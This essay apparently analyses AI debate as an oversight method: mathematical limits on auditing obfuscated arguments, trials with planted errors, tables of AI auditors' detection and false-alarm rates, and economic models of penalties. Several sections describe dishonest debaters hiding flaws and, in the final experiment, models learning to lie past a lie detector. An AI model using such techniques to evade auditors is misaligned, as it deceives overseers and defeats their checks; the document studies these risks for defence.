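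Sensitivity multiplies from one level of an argument to the next. In Barnes and Christiano's construction, each claim needs both of its parts, so ρ is 2 at every split and 2^k after k rounds, which matches the count of steps. Now suppose an argument has five levels, and every claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 sub-claims. With ρ = 4 at each level, the total sensitivity is 4^5 = 1,024. This is far smaller than the 9.5 billion steps at the bottom of the tree, but it is as bad as a chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold, even though no single level is fragile.

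### A limit on every audit that relies on asking

Li and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no auditor can do much better than checking at random. This holds even if the auditor reads the whole argument, chooses each check based on the last one, questions the debaters and lets the honest debater guide the search.

Their theorem compares two situations with the same argument tree. In one, human judgement on the smallest steps makes the conclusion true. In the other, human judgement differs on some of those steps and the conclusion is false. A checker can see the whole tree, talk freely with the dishonest debater and put at most m questions to human judgement. Li and colleagues treat the judge and an honest opponent as a single checker, so the opponent's help is already included, and so are any questions it asks. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and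 the tree is k levels deep, then for any such checker there is a way of placing the flaws so that its chance of accepting the conclusion differs between the two situations by at most

m·ρ^(−k).

Deterrence depends on this difference. An audit condemns the flawed argument with probability δ and the sound one with probability f, and the theorem gives an upper bound on δ − f. Combined with the condition a·(δ − f)·L ≥ g, this bound means that no penalty below g·ρ^k/(a·m) can deter flaws placed this way, however the auditor chooses the checks. This minimum penalty depends on a·m, the average number of checks per debate, so concentrating the same number of checks in rarer, deeper audits doesn't lower it.

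In the five-level example, asking 20 questions gives a difference of at most 2%. To be right 90% of the time in both situations, a checker would need to ask at least 0.8 × 1,024, or about 820, questions. With 20 rounds of Barnes and Christiano's splitting, it would need about 840,000.

The proof starts with the sound argument. For any checker, the probabilities of asking about each step add up to at most m. If the whole tree has sensitivity R, one can randomly draw a set of steps whose reversal would overturn the conclusion, with each step having at most a 1/R chance of being in the set. On average, the checker's probabilities for the steps in the drawn set add up to at most m/R, so at least one set has a total no higher than that. The proof places the flaws in that set. Until the checker asks about one of those steps, it gets the same answers as in the sound argument and behaves the same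 way. Its verdicts can therefore differ only when it asks about a flawed step, which it does with a probability of at most m/R.

We still need to show that R is at least ρ^k. At the top of the tree, some critical set of branches gets at most 1/ρ of the attention. Inside each of those branches, some critical set gets at most 1/ρ of what the branch receives, and the same holds at each level below. After k levels, the flawed steps get at most 1/ρ^k of the total.

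Researchers in query complexity already knew of this kind of scaling. Li and colleagues add the features of a debate, such as the visible tree and the conversation with the dishonest debater, and show that checking can come close to the limit. If ρ is the highest sensitivity at any split, an auditor who follows the weights from the top of the tree to the bottom has a chance of at least ρ^(−k) per attempt of reaching a false step. The same paper bases a new debate protocol on this result.

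A dishonest debater doesn't need to know anything about the audit plan. Although the theorem allows the flaws to be placed after the checker has chosen its strategy, the proof places them at random without using that strategy, so they are equally hard on average for every auditor to find. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the location of the false step is random in much the same way without anyone planning it, because it depends on statements that nobody can settle.

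### When the detection probability isn't near zero

Under the theorem's assumptions, the detection probability δ for hidden flaws in long, sensitive arguments is near zero, and more frequent audits don't change it. But these assumptions are strong, and real audits may break several of them.

An auditor often has some idea of where errors are likely to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate gives the example of code review. Finding a bug by reading code is difficult, but the structure of the code often shows where bugs are likely, and the reviewer can ask for tests of those parts. Even modest hints help a lot if they are available at every level. Suppose the argument is repeatedly split in half, and at each split the auditor can guess with 70% accuracy which half contains the false step. After ten splits, a single guided check has a 2.8% chance of finding the false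 step, compared with 0.1% for a random check. At 90% accuracy, the chance is 35% after ten splits and 12% after twenty.

A hint that works only once helps the auditor far less. If the auditor is 80% confident that the flaw is in a particular tenth of the steps, checking there multiplies δ by eight, but the debater can undo that with three more rounds of splitting.

Barnes and Christiano's recipe is meant to leave the auditor without hints by using sub-claims whose probabilities are as close as possible to 50%. There is very little evidence on how well debaters can do this. A reader of their post noticed that in one of the physics examples, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. That suggests the hints were missing, but it is only one example, and the honest debater was a person with about the same training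 as their opponent. An auditor with better tools might have done better.

The chance of finding a flaw also depends on the argument's length. Twenty random checks find a lone flaw 31% of the time in an argument with 64 steps, but only 0.002% of the time in one with a million. Barnes and Christiano's published physics arguments were short enough for an auditor to read every node. At that size, the obstacle to a complete audit would be judging each step with enough confidence. Nobody has yet reported a natural-language argument with a million distinct steps, and AI systems would probably have to write one.

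AI systems could also help check the steps. In the theorem, m counts every question put to human judgement, but a model trained to predict human verdicts can answer questions far faster than people can, and a million predictions take an ordinary amount of computing. If the model wrongly rejected one true step in a thousand and reliably rejected the false one, people would have to check about 1,050 steps out of about a million. This helps only up to a point, because twenty more rounds of splitting would raise the number of steps to about a trillion. It also fails if the model accepts the false step, and a debater trained against the model would have a reason to look for false steps that it accepts.

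The theorem treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn the verdict on a step is to ask a human, and no verdict gives any information about another. It also assumes that each step at the bottom of the tree involves a different question. Real arguments reuse premises, and if a premise that supports a hundred steps is false, one check exposes it. If every step involved the same question, a single check would settle the whole argument.

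Chen and colleagues show that if the answers come from a polynomial of low degree, their verifier needs only one question, provided that the AI system trying to deceive it has limited computing power. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a small share of points, so a false version is wrong at almost every point. Any database can be converted into this form. Human judgement has no known form of this kind, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" that produces it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough to get past the limit.

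Finally, dishonest debaters may not be able to build obfuscated arguments for most questions. A reader commenting on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed trying to show that such arguments are possible only in particular circumstances, which people could then learn to recognise. To hide a flaw, a debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with factoring, but the reader thought that it might often be difficult, and that people might be able to tell when it is. The reader suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test to see what gets in the way. The proposal might fail, the reader added, because a system may believe something after seeing many relevant examples in training, and an argument based on those examples has no short chain of steps to inspect.

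A reply to the comment distinguished weak cases from strong ones. Weak cases are probably common. For example, a debater asked for the best plan may offer the best one it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more time can then win by finding the better plan. An audit with a hundred times the usual effort would have a good chance of catching flaws like these, and δ would rise steadily with the money spent. Factoring is a strong case, because a search reveals almost nothing about the factors until it finds them. According to the reply, one would have to show that such a wide gap occurs only alongside extra structure that a judge could exploit.

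Nobody has shown this, and the physics debates between people are evidence against it, because their questions had none of the special features of factoring. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take those debates as a sign that trained debaters are likely to arrive at obfuscated arguments in some settings. But the flaws in the physics arguments may have been only moderately well hidden, among a few dozen steps, and a determined auditor might have found many of them.

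## Measuring the chance of detection with planted errors

The calculations so far put the detection probability δ anywhere between almost zero and 88%, depending on how many steps are false and how well the auditor can guess where they are. For real arguments, a developer usually knows neither, but can instead measure δ by planting errors in arguments and counting how many auditors find.

### Running the trial

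The tester starts with sound arguments of the kind the debaters produce. In some of them, the tester changes one step so that the conclusion no longer follows, and records which one. The auditors get the changed arguments mixed with the untouched ones and don't know how many contain an error. They should have the same time, tools and instructions as in a real audit.

The tester should count how many of the flawed arguments the auditors reject, and how many they reject by naming the flawed step and giving a valid reason. The first count gives δ if the scheme punishes every rejection, and the second gives δ if it punishes only confirmed flaws.

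The untouched arguments are used to measure the false-alarm rate f. An auditor that rejects everything finds every planted error but deters nobody, because it rejects correct arguments too. Some AI models come close to this. In a proof-checking test from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, while GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected 12%.

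Suppose the auditors find 12 of 40 planted errors. The best estimate of δ is then 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. The developer should use the lower end to set the penalty, because flaws that are harder to find require a larger penalty. If one debate in twenty is audited, the penalty must be 67g for a δ of 30% and 111g for a δ of 18%. If the developer chose 67g and δ was actually 18%, the expected penalty for a flawed argument would be only 0.6g, and the debater would still gain from it on average.

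The cautious estimate of the false alarm rate f is the upper end of its range. If the auditors reject none of 40 sound arguments, f could still be as high as 7%. The difference δ − f might then be only 11 percentage points, which raises the penalty to about 180g. This figure is conservative, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. Showing that f is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sound arguments with no false alarms.

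Now suppose the auditors find none of 300 planted errors. If δ were 1%, they would have a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of missing all 300, so δ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The penalty would then have to be at least 2,000g. But the lower end of the interval for δ is zero, so we can't conclude from the trial that any penalty is large enough.

These intervals assume that every trial is independent. If four auditors each examine the same ten flawed arguments, there are 40 results but only ten different errors. The results are much better evidence of how auditors handle those ten errors than of how they would handle a new one.

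### Errors planted in medical papers

The *BMJ*, a medical journal, has twice hosted trials like this with human reviewers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 people from its list of reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Godlee and colleagues were mainly testing the effects of anonymity, and they found that neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many errors the reviewers detected.

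This gives a δ of about 25% for a single error. The chance of finding at least one of the eight errors was 84%. The 25% figure is the relevant one for an obfuscated argument, which may contain only one false step.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers. They sent everyone the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Some reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-study package. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29 and 33% of the total. Training had only a slight effect. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

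Detection rates for individual errors differed widely from the average. Reviewers most often noticed the biased assignment of patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper pointed this out, so they must have found several of the other errors much less often. Debaters can choose what kind of flaw to use, so a developer needs a separate δ for each kind and has to base the penalty on the lowest one.

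Reviewers also differ in how well they detect errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of noticing each error. Some reviewers were evidently more able or careful than others, so a trial that uses only the best auditors will overestimate δ for the rest.

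The reviewers were doing an ordinary review, and a real audit could take far longer. These counts also cover only missed errors. To set a penalty, a developer would need to know how often the same reviewers object to something correct.

### AI auditors that can't say where the error is

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can tell that it is wrong but not where. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) looked for a similar gap in language models by comparing two ways of choosing between two of a model's own answers. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a criticism of each answer, and a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was. If the scores lead to better choices than the criticisms, the model can detect flaws it can't explain.

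The scores did better than the criticisms for summaries of texts and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The criticisms did better for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading-comprehension test. For summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues warned that a model might sometimes recognise a weak summary by its writing style without noticing any particular flaw.

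Tyen and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that models generally struggled to find the mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could often repair the answer once told where the mistake was. Their test used short tasks, such as sorting words and multistep arithmetic. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with newer models that reason at length before answering, and found that they were better at locating errors.

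The gap between rejecting a flawed solution and locating its first error persists on harder problems. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours checking 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step. When GPT-5 judged every step, it rejected 94% of the flawed solutions and 14% of the sound ones, but it correctly located the first error in only about 68% of the flawed ones.

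GPT-5 rejected about 80% of the flawed solutions where it got the first error wrong, nearly six times the rate for sound solutions, so a general tendency to reject doesn't explain these rejections. It had apparently detected that something was wrong. In some of these cases it may have flagged a later step that depended on the error, since the annotators marked those steps as wrong too. When Pandit and colleagues asked only for the first error, GPT-5 identified the right step in 63% of the flawed solutions and marked a step as wrong in 21% of the sound ones.

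In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 888 university-level proofs written by AI. They chose proofs on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts, so these are harder to judge than a random sample. Experts marked the errors, and another model compared each auditor's explanation with the experts'.

The table applies the deterrence condition to four of these models, assuming that the developer audits one debate in twenty and punishes every rejection. The last column shows an honest debater's expected loss per debate from false alarms.

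| Auditor | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs rejected | Smallest penalty that deters | Honest debater's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 55% | 21% | 38g | 0.40g |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% | 41g | 0.45g |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% | 47g | 0.14g |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% | 58g | 0.10g |

Claude Opus 4.8 misses most of the flawed proofs, so it needs the heaviest penalty. But it rejects so few sound proofs that honest debaters lose only a quarter as much as they do with GPT-5.5. A developer who compared auditors by detection rate alone would choose GPT-5.5, and honest debaters would lose more as a result. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from being too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error. Clearer instructions might prevent some of them.

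If the scheme punished only confirmed flaws, δ for GPT-5.5 would fall from 73% to 55%. Confirmation should also remove many false alarms, so δ − f could rise or fall.

Repeating the audit can help. Kong and colleagues also trained a smaller model to check proofs and tested it on 94 proofs it hadn't seen. Running it eight times and rejecting a proof if any run objected raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of sound proofs rejected rose only from 19% to 21%.

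Research papers are longer and less uniform than exam proofs. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Four runs together found 38%, whereas four independent runs at 21% each would have found about 60%. Some errors are evidently hard to find on every run, so a second audit of the same kind adds less than the first.

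Detection has improved quickly since then. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 proof errors from the same collection, all in mathematics and computer science. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them. Google's tool found 90%, with a 95% interval of about 74 to 96%. The tool divides a paper into parts, uses more computing on the difficult ones and combines the reports. The improvement over 21% is partly due to more lenient grading than in the original test. The newer model's training data may also have included some of the retraction notices.

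Jayaram and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test. When they offered the tool to authors at a theoretical computer science conference, 56% of survey respondents said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. One of the most common complaints was that the tool marked correct arguments as wrong.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrote proofs as separate blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and had a model check the blocks one by one. In 100 mathematics papers whose authors had disclosed 109 errors, GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs. They also tested the stronger GPT-5.5 on AI-written proofs of research problems, where expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of these in the original proofs and 66% in the rewritten ones. An answer counted only if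 it explained what was wrong. With so few errors, the 95% interval for the second figure is roughly 47 to 82%. Only three of the 16 proofs were sound, which is too few to estimate f.

About 77% of the model's objections to the rewritten proofs were right. Many of these tests report this figure, called precision. High precision doesn't imply a low false-alarm rate, because precision also depends on the share of arguments in the test that are flawed. With GPT-5.5's rates from the table, 78% of rejected proofs would be flawed if half of all proofs were, but only 15% if one in twenty were. If penalties make flawed arguments rare, most of the arguments auditors reject will be sound.

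### Why planted errors are usually too easy

Someone who plants an error knows why the step is wrong, so an auditor with similar knowledge can usually spot it when checking that step. A planted error may also clash with the rest of the argument, which still fits the correct version. Pandit and colleagues used the models' own mistakes partly because artificially inserted errors may not resemble them.

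Natural errors avoid the clash, but they are still a selected sample. Son and colleagues used errors that the papers' own authors had admitted, and Pandit and colleagues used errors that annotators had identified. An error that nobody has found isn't in any answer key, and an auditor who reports one may be scored as raising a false alarm. These tests therefore measure δ only for errors that at least one careful reader has already located, which leaves out obfuscated arguments.

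Even for errors that people can find, the detection rate on one set of errors is a poor guide to the rate on another. A model trained to check mathematical steps scored 78 out of 100 at finding the first error in an older benchmark and 37 on the solutions in *Hard2Verify*. Detection also depends on who wrote the argument. As auditors, both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the largest in those by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. A developer would therefore have to repeat the trial whenever the debaters improved.

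A tester can make planted errors harder to find by asking people to mislead deliberately. Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries, and evaluators found the intended flaws about 50% more often when they had a model's criticisms. A tester could also have an AI system plant many errors and keep the ones that auditors miss. But the planter still knows which step is false, unlike the dishonest debater in Barnes and Christiano's construction.

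For obfuscated arguments, a developer should treat the result of a planted-error trial as an upper estimate of the detection probability, δ. If the result is low, the scheme is unlikely to work, but a high result shows only that it may deter ordinary mistakes.

### A test with two secret primes

To test auditors on a flaw that neither debater can locate, the tester needs to know something the debaters don't. The RSA-2048 example suggests a way to arrange this:

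1. The tester picks two different large primes at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n.
2. The dishonest debater claims that n is prime. It lists N ranges that cover every place where the smaller factor could be, and says of each that it contains no factor of n.
3. Exactly one of these claims is false. The tester can see which by looking up the smaller prime. As with RSA-2048, both debaters know that n isn't prime but can't tell which claim is false.
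4. The auditor reads the argument, questions the debaters and may check up to m of the ranges.

If the two primes have the same number of binary digits, the smaller one is more than 70% of the square root of n. Ranges of equal width starting from 2 would therefore give the auditor a large hint. The tester should divide only the interval where the smaller prime can lie, with boundaries that make every range equally likely to contain it.

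The auditor also needs a way to check a range. For a number as large as RSA-2048, even a millionth of the possible factors is far too many to search, so a program given the primes has to answer the auditor's questions. It should accept questions only about single ranges on the list. If the auditor could ask about several ranges at once, it could find the false claim among 1,024 in ten questions by halving the list each time.

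With 1,024 ranges and 20 checks, random checking would find the false claim about 2% of the time, or roughly six times in 300 trials. Six finds give an interval of about 1 to 4%. At the lower end, the penalty would have to be more than 2,000g, about twice what the exact calculation gives. Even 300 trials therefore leave a lot of uncertainty when δ is this small.

The tester knows in advance the success rate that random checking should achieve, and can use it to look for mistakes in the trial. If an auditor found the false claim 30 times in 300, the location would almost certainly have leaked, perhaps through a poor random number generator. The tester could also vary the length of the argument and check that the success rate halves each time the number of ranges doubles, as it should.

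A similar comparison would be informative for ordinary arguments with one planted error. If the auditors' success rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, they are doing no better than random checks. If it falls more slowly, they are getting hints about where the error is, and the tester can estimate how much those hints help.

The test would also show what auditors do when they are sure a conclusion is false but can't find the error. A careful auditor would report that it found nothing, but a less careful one might claim the error is in a range it never checked. The tester would know if that claim was wrong, having planted the error. This behavior is especially worth measuring in AI auditors because the models in the table rejected many flawed proofs for the wrong reason.

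To measure false alarms, the tester can mix in numbers that really are prime, with the same kind of list, so that every claim is true. The auditor must not have a primality test, because it could then settle the question without examining the argument. The debaters can have one, but they must not share its result.

Factoring is an extreme case, so its result is a lower estimate of δ for ordinary arguments with the same number of steps, while planted errors give an upper estimate. Suppose the factoring trial gives 2% and the planted-error trial gives 30%. If one debate in twenty is audited, the required penalty is between 67g and 1,000g, before allowing for false alarms and the width of the intervals. A developer who wanted to use the smaller figure would need evidence that debaters can't hide flaws in ordinary arguments as well as they can with secret primes.

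## Predicting how trained debaters respond to the penalty

A planted-error trial estimates the detection probability δ for one set of flaws. Training with the penalty changes which flaws debaters use, and this changes δ. The penalty applies only to flaws that auditors find, so training discourages only those flaws.

### Which flaws survive

With a gain of g = 1, an audit probability of a = 10% and a penalty of L = 100, a flaw that audits detect half the time has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. That is five times the gain, so training on these rewards should remove it. A hidden flaw with a detection probability δ of 0.1% has an expected penalty of only 0.01, so the debater keeps 99% of the gain. The expected penalty equals the gain when δ = g/(a·L), which is 10% here, so any flaw that audits detect less often than that still raises the debater's expected reward.

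The debater doesn't need to plan any of this. Suppose it starts by arguing honestly 50% of the time, using findable flaws 49.9% of the time and hidden flaws 0.1% of the time. On average, findable flaws earn 4 less than honest arguments, and hidden flaws earn 0.99 more. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies each strategy's share by e^(0.1r), where r is the strategy's average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

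| Updates | Honest arguments | Findable flaws | Hidden flaws | Flaws caught per 10,000 debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 250 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 30 | 96% | almost 0 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 60 | 57% | almost 0 | 43% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2% | almost 0 | 98% | 1 |

The scheme works after ten updates. After a hundred, nearly all the arguments are flawed, but the scheme still appears to work because only one audit in a thousand catches a flaw.

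The model assumes a hidden flaw beats an honest argument in every debate. A debater that knows the right answer and can defend it may win just as often with an honest argument, in which case g is close to zero and hidden flaws have no advantage. The bad outcome is therefore most likely on questions where the right answer is hard to find or defend, which are the questions people most want debate for.

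### Telling fewer flaws from better-hidden ones

The most direct test is a set of questions whose answers the developer knows and keeps out of training. If every flawed argument in the table defends a wrong answer, the debater gets about 2% of these questions wrong after ten updates and 98% wrong after a hundred. A hundred questions would be enough to show the difference. The test is weaker if debaters can recognise the questions and behave differently on them. Questions with known answers also tend to be easier, so honest arguments may do better on them than on other questions.

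Repeating the planted-error trial shows whether auditors have become worse at finding ordinary flaws. If they still find planted errors at the old rate but catch fewer flaws in real debates, ordinary flaws have become rarer. The trial doesn't show whether hidden flaws have replaced them.

A lone flaw is harder to find in a longer argument, so a developer should be suspicious if arguments grow longer after the penalty is introduced and accuracy doesn't improve. The developer could also reserve a second kind of audit that is never used for penalties, and run it on arguments from before and after the change. It may catch flaws that debaters have learned to hide from the ordinary audit. But an obfuscated argument would probably pass both audits, so a clean result is less reassuring than good accuracy on questions with known answers.

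### The economics of avoidance

Hiding a flaw took no effort in that example. Human offenders usually have to spend money or effort to avoid being caught, and economists have studied how this affects Becker's case for heavy punishment. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that when offenders can lower their chance of being caught in this way, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) showed that heavier punishment or more enforcement can even increase crime.

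For example, suppose a debater takes part in 100 debates. A flawed argument gains it 1 in half of them and 3 in the other half, and the expected penalty for a findable flaw, a·δ·L, is 2. The debater uses flawed arguments only where they gain 3, for a total net gain of 50. It could also learn to hide flaws so well that the penalty becomes negligible, at a one-time loss of 160. It would then gain from flawed arguments in all 100 debates, but its net gain would be only 200 − 160 = 40, so it does better without learning to hide flaws.

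Now the developer raises the penalty by a quarter, which brings the expected penalty to 2.5. Findable flaws now yield only 25, so hidden flaws, which yield 40, are the better choice. The number of flawed arguments doubles from 50 to 100, and auditors catch almost none of them. Auditing a quarter more debates would have the same effect.

If learning to hide flaws cost more than 200, it would never be worthwhile, and heavier penalties would deter as usual. It becomes worthwhile when the gain from hidden flaws can exceed that cost. This is worrying for AI systems because most of the cost comes during training, when the system happens on the technique, and the system can then use it in every later debate.

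Hiding a flaw may also reduce the debater's payoff in each argument. In Barnes and Christiano's construction, every extra round of splitting halves δ. With g = 1, a = 10% and L = 100 as before, a debater that starts from a δ of 50% and loses 0.01 per extra round does best with eight rounds. These reduce its payoff by 0.08 and leave an expected penalty of about 0.02, so it keeps 90% of the gain. If the developer raises L to 10,000, the debater uses fifteen rounds and still keeps 83%. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than 10^29. But if each round reduced its payoff by 0.18, the original penalty of 100 would be enough.

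This suggests discouraging hiding directly as well as adjusting the penalty. Tabbach and Nussim's *Controlling Avoidance* compares regulating avoidance in advance, for example by taxing it, with punishing it afterwards, and finds that regulation in advance, where feasible, weakens the incentive to avoid. In debate, the developer could deduct reward for every extra split. But honest debaters who need long arguments would lose reward too, and no such deduction could distinguish their splits from those used to hide flaws.

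Another option is to make the safer course more attractive. Nussim and Tabbach found that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance. Suppose the safer course earned 1 more in each of the 100 debates. Flawed arguments would then gain 0 in half the debates and 2 in the rest. Hiding flaws would gain 100 in total but lose 160, and a findable flaw would gain 2 but lose 2.5, so neither would be worthwhile. If the safer course is conceding, however, a reward that large may also teach the system to give up on questions it could have answered.

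Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to avoid punishment, because what they spend on avoidance can replace more expensive punishments such as prison. This argument doesn't help much with debate, because lowering a debater's reward uses no resources and the debater's effort to hide a flaw leaves the wrong answer in place.

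### What tax audits and fraud investigations miss

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers at random to estimate how much tax people evade. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg et al., 2025) studied 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including about 12,000 audits of people in the top 1%. Auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report 4 to 5% of their true income. In the top 0.01%, they found only 0.6%, which at face value would make the richest taxpayers by far the most honest.

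Other records suggested otherwise. After the US government began cracking down on offshore accounts in 2008, some foreign banks handed over their records, and about 50,000 taxpayers entered a programme to disclose what they had hidden. For 98 of them, an earlier random audit had specifically examined whether they reported their foreign accounts. The auditors had flagged fewer than five, so the detection probability was about 4% at most.

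The sample is small and probably makes the auditors look worse than they were, because people they had already caught had nothing left to disclose. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the full set of random audits, where auditors found undeclared offshore accounts far less often than would be expected from the disclosures. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% were on the researchers' lists of people who had come forward.

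Auditors also tended to miss evasion through private businesses, because they rarely opened the tax return of a business owned by the person they were examining. When the IRS audited a random sample of one kind of private company for 2003 and 2004, it found that about 20% of net business income had not been reported. With allowances for both kinds of evasion, the top 1%'s share of all unreported income rises from 11% to between 21% and 44%. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about evasion that nobody observed.

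Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. Paying is more worthwhile for people with a lot to hide and a high chance of an audit. In an average year from 2007 to 2013, the IRS audited 17% of the top 0.01%. In the abstract of their 2021 version, Guyton and colleagues give these high audit rates as one reason rich taxpayers adopt concealment. The data clearly show that audits missed sophisticated evasion, but not that frequent audits caused it, and the rich have other reasons to want secrecy.

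An audit that finds nothing can be hard to interpret, as audits of large partnerships show. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Tax Enforcement* (2023), counted 20,052 large partnerships in tax year 2019, many with other partnerships as partners. The IRS audited 54. From 2010 to 2018, more than 80% of its audits of large partnerships ended without any change to the return, about twice the rate for large corporations. According to a *Tax Notes* article quoted by Eide Bailly (2023), an accounting firm, when audits led to a change, it favoured the partnership by $264,000 on average.

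Either these partnerships were unusually law-abiding or the auditors couldn't trace the money. GAO (2014) had earlier suggested that obstacles facing the auditors might explain the meagre results. Guyton and colleagues cite a study in which audits of complex partnerships brought in $20 for every dollar spent, against $10 for simple ones, which also points to evasion. But the no-change rate can't show which explanation is right, and neither can a falling catch rate in debate. TIGTA (2026), the US Treasury's watchdog for the tax system, still describes the no-change rate for partnership audits as traditionally high.

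An event that suddenly makes detection more likely can help show how much an ordinary check misses. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms, after the Enron scandal. Its former clients then came under much closer scrutiny. If those clients had been about as honest as other companies, the extra fraud found at them shows how much usually stays hidden. Dyck and his co-authors estimate that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit fraud in a given year.

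### Where the comparison with debate ends

Once the IRS had the banks' records, its detection probability could rise from a few per cent towards certainty. No such records exist for an obfuscated argument. A third of corporate fraud comes to light, which would be a very good detection rate for a flaw hidden among a million steps.

In other ways, the developer has an advantage over the IRS. It can see every argument in full, set the rewards for every course of action, run the same debate many times, and retrain a debater that misbehaves.

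People can respond to a penalty they have never received, because they read about convictions and imagine their own. A model in training responds mainly to the rewards it receives, and it may never be penalised for a well-hidden flaw. With an audit probability of 10% and a δ of 0.1%, a penalty of 20,000 times the gain should deter in theory, since the expected penalty is twice the gain. Yet a debater that uses such a flaw 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never being penalised, and then its rewards are the same as if there were no penalty. A debater told about the rule might take it into account anyway, but it would be unwise to count on that, because training rewards a debater for what happened in past debates, not for reasoning about penalties it might have received.

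### Training against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran an experiment that comes close to testing the deterrence condition. They built 65,000 examples in which an AI assistant answers a question about background information it has, once truthfully and once with a lie that contradicts the information. They used 5% of the examples to train a detector that looks for signs of lying in a language model's internal activity. During labelling, a simulated reviewer who could recognise lies checked every response the detector flagged, so false alarms didn't count against truthful answers.

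The scheme gave a reward of 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for an undetected lie, and −1 for a detected lie. In the terms of the deterrence condition, the gain from lying undetected is 1, the loss from being caught is 3, and the audit probability is 100%. The detection probability δ is the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it flags. The condition 3δ ≥ 1 predicts that any detector that flags more than a third of lies should be enough to deter lying.

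Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, a method in which the model generates its own answers and learns from how they score. The models lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it flags, was below about 75%. One model trained with a detector that flagged 57% of lies ended up lying 93% of the time. At a 57% detection rate, lies from the original examples would have brought an average loss of 1.7 against a gain of 1. But the model had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, so the detector no longer caught 57% of its lies. With a detector that flagged 95% of lies, a model lied only 8% of the time.

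The comparison with the formula is rough because the models were trained on a second model's estimate of these rewards and also lost reward for drifting too far from their starting point. Still, the gap between one third and roughly three quarters gives some idea of how wrong a calculation can be if it treats δ as fixed. Other experiments have also found that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide their misbehaviour from it.

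The results were much better with DPO, which trains the model on a fixed collection of answers instead of letting it try its own. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to a GRPO model trying several answers to each question and learning which get past the detector, whereas a DPO model has only one pair of answers per question to learn from. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as they tightened this restriction and rose to about 90% as they loosened it.

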